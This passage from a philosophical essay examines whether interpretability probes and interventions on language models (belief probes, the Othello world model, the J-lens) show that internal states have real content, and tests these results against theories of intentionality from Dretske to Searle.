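The word "rugby" on its own doesn't express a claim about anything. If the lens showed "Peano", "arithmetic" and "incomplete", we wouldn't know whether the model believed Peano had proved the theorem, doubted it, or was only tracking what Luke had said. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should try to find a system's attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside. A central part of this challenge is what he calls "thought logging", building systems to record all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time. The methods he considers include probes and philosophical theories of content.

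To interpret a log like this, we would need to know when a state counts as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, which a representation can meet to different degrees:

- Accuracy: what we read from it is reasonably accurate on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the readings are consistent, don't change when we rephrase a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "A and B".
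- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model tends to use it as a belief in determining what to output.

Harding's condition about misrepresentation is redundant here, they say, because anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly.

Some early probes for belief failed these standards badly. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", and the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time on common facts. The sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added some, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would give, even after the probes had trained on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently found something that correlated with truth in the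 original sentences, perhaps only that certain words belong together. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that even in closely related sentences about cities, the direction that separated true from false could differ between positive and negative statements. These results are from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a probe can score well without detecting what it is named for.

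### Who supplies the label

This problem is general, because the researcher decides that the probe will look for truth, and any test set of settled facts will fit other labels too. Herrmann and Levinstein mention "true and easily verifiable online" and "true and believed by most Westerners". Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that the model as a whole represents a class of appropriate text and not the world directly. On a view like his, Llama-2's map might be a record of how people write about places.

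The best reply is that interventions succeed or fail regardless of what anyone calls the state. If the activations in the Othello network were unrelated to the board, changing them to match a new position would not have produced the legal moves for that position. Experiments can also show that a label is wrong. Researchers found that "mine" and "yours" fit the network much better than "black" and "white", which had seemed the obvious labels.

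This reply answers the suggestion that the label is arbitrary, but it doesn't rule out every alternative. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves structure (a homomorphism). More than one such mapping fits the Othello board. Reflecting the board across the diagonal turns A4 into D1 and F5 into E6, but it leaves the starting position the same and turns every legal game into another legal game. If we reinterpret the network's inputs, internal states and outputs in this way, every probe and every intervention works as before. So we can't determine from these experiments whether a state is about A4 or D1, just as we couldn't determine from the truth of whole sentences whether "Flopsy" referred to Flopsy.

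It seems natural to say that the state is about A4 because that is what people mean by "A4". In that case, the reference comes from outside the network, through the history of the symbols. That history is thin in the main experiment, because a computer generated the random games and nobody ever put a disc on A4. Li and colleagues also trained a network on championship games, in which people did place discs, and a probe could read the board from that network with an error rate as low as 9.4 per cent. If one network's states are about real discs and the other's only about positions in an abstract game, probes won't reveal the difference.

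The J-lens avoids part of the problem, because its labels come from the model's own vocabulary and from the effects of the model's activations on its output. But it finds a disposition to produce the *word* "rugby", which leaves open whether that word, as the model uses it, refers to the game. Mandelkern and Linzen tried to answer that question with the history of words.

### What each theory would count as evidence

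Someone who already accepts a theory of content can say which of these results matter:

| Theory | What it requires | Which results count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dretske's early theory | The state carries information about the thing | Othello and the map of places, though neither probe is accurate enough to show a probability of 1 |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | Other causes of the state depend on the right one | None yet, because the interventions test what a state does and not what its causes depend on |
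| Biological or learned function | Training preserved the state because it corresponded to the thing | Othello most clearly, and the map of places if the model uses it |
| Functional role | The state has the right connections with other states and with behaviour | All the interventions, especially the many uses of "France" |
| Kripke's chains | The name reached the model through earlier speakers | None directly, though a probe might help to show whether the model keeps two people of the same name apart |
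| Searle | The system has causal powers equal to the brain's | None |
| Phenomenal intentionality | The state has its content because of what it is like to be in it | None directly |

The Othello result is strongest under theories based on function. Shea's account, for example, requires a relation to the world that the system can exploit, and internal processes that use that relation to perform a task. As Coelho Mollo and Millière suggested, tracking the pieces helps a network predict moves. It is plausible that the map of places likewise helps a model predict text, but a probe can't establish that it does.

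Searle could accept all of these results without changing his view. Suppose the man in the Chinese room does the Othello network's arithmetic by hand. An experimenter replaces some of his numbers, and the move he passes out is now legal on the altered board. The man still doesn't know that the numbers have anything to do with a game. Searle would say the experimenter has discovered how one set of symbols depends on another, which is more syntax. No experiment of this kind could count against him, because it can only find states of the program and their effects, but he would still have to say what an experiment should look for instead.

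The 2026 results might matter indirectly to supporters of phenomenal intentionality. According to global workspace theory, the brain makes information conscious by broadcasting it to many specialized processes. If this also explains experience, a similar organization in a model would be some evidence that the model has experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that. They claim to have found several of the *functions* of conscious access, but say the model lacks some of the architecture the theory describes, such as signals that loop back through the brain. Even if Claude has experiences, those experiences might not be about rugby when "Rugby" is active.
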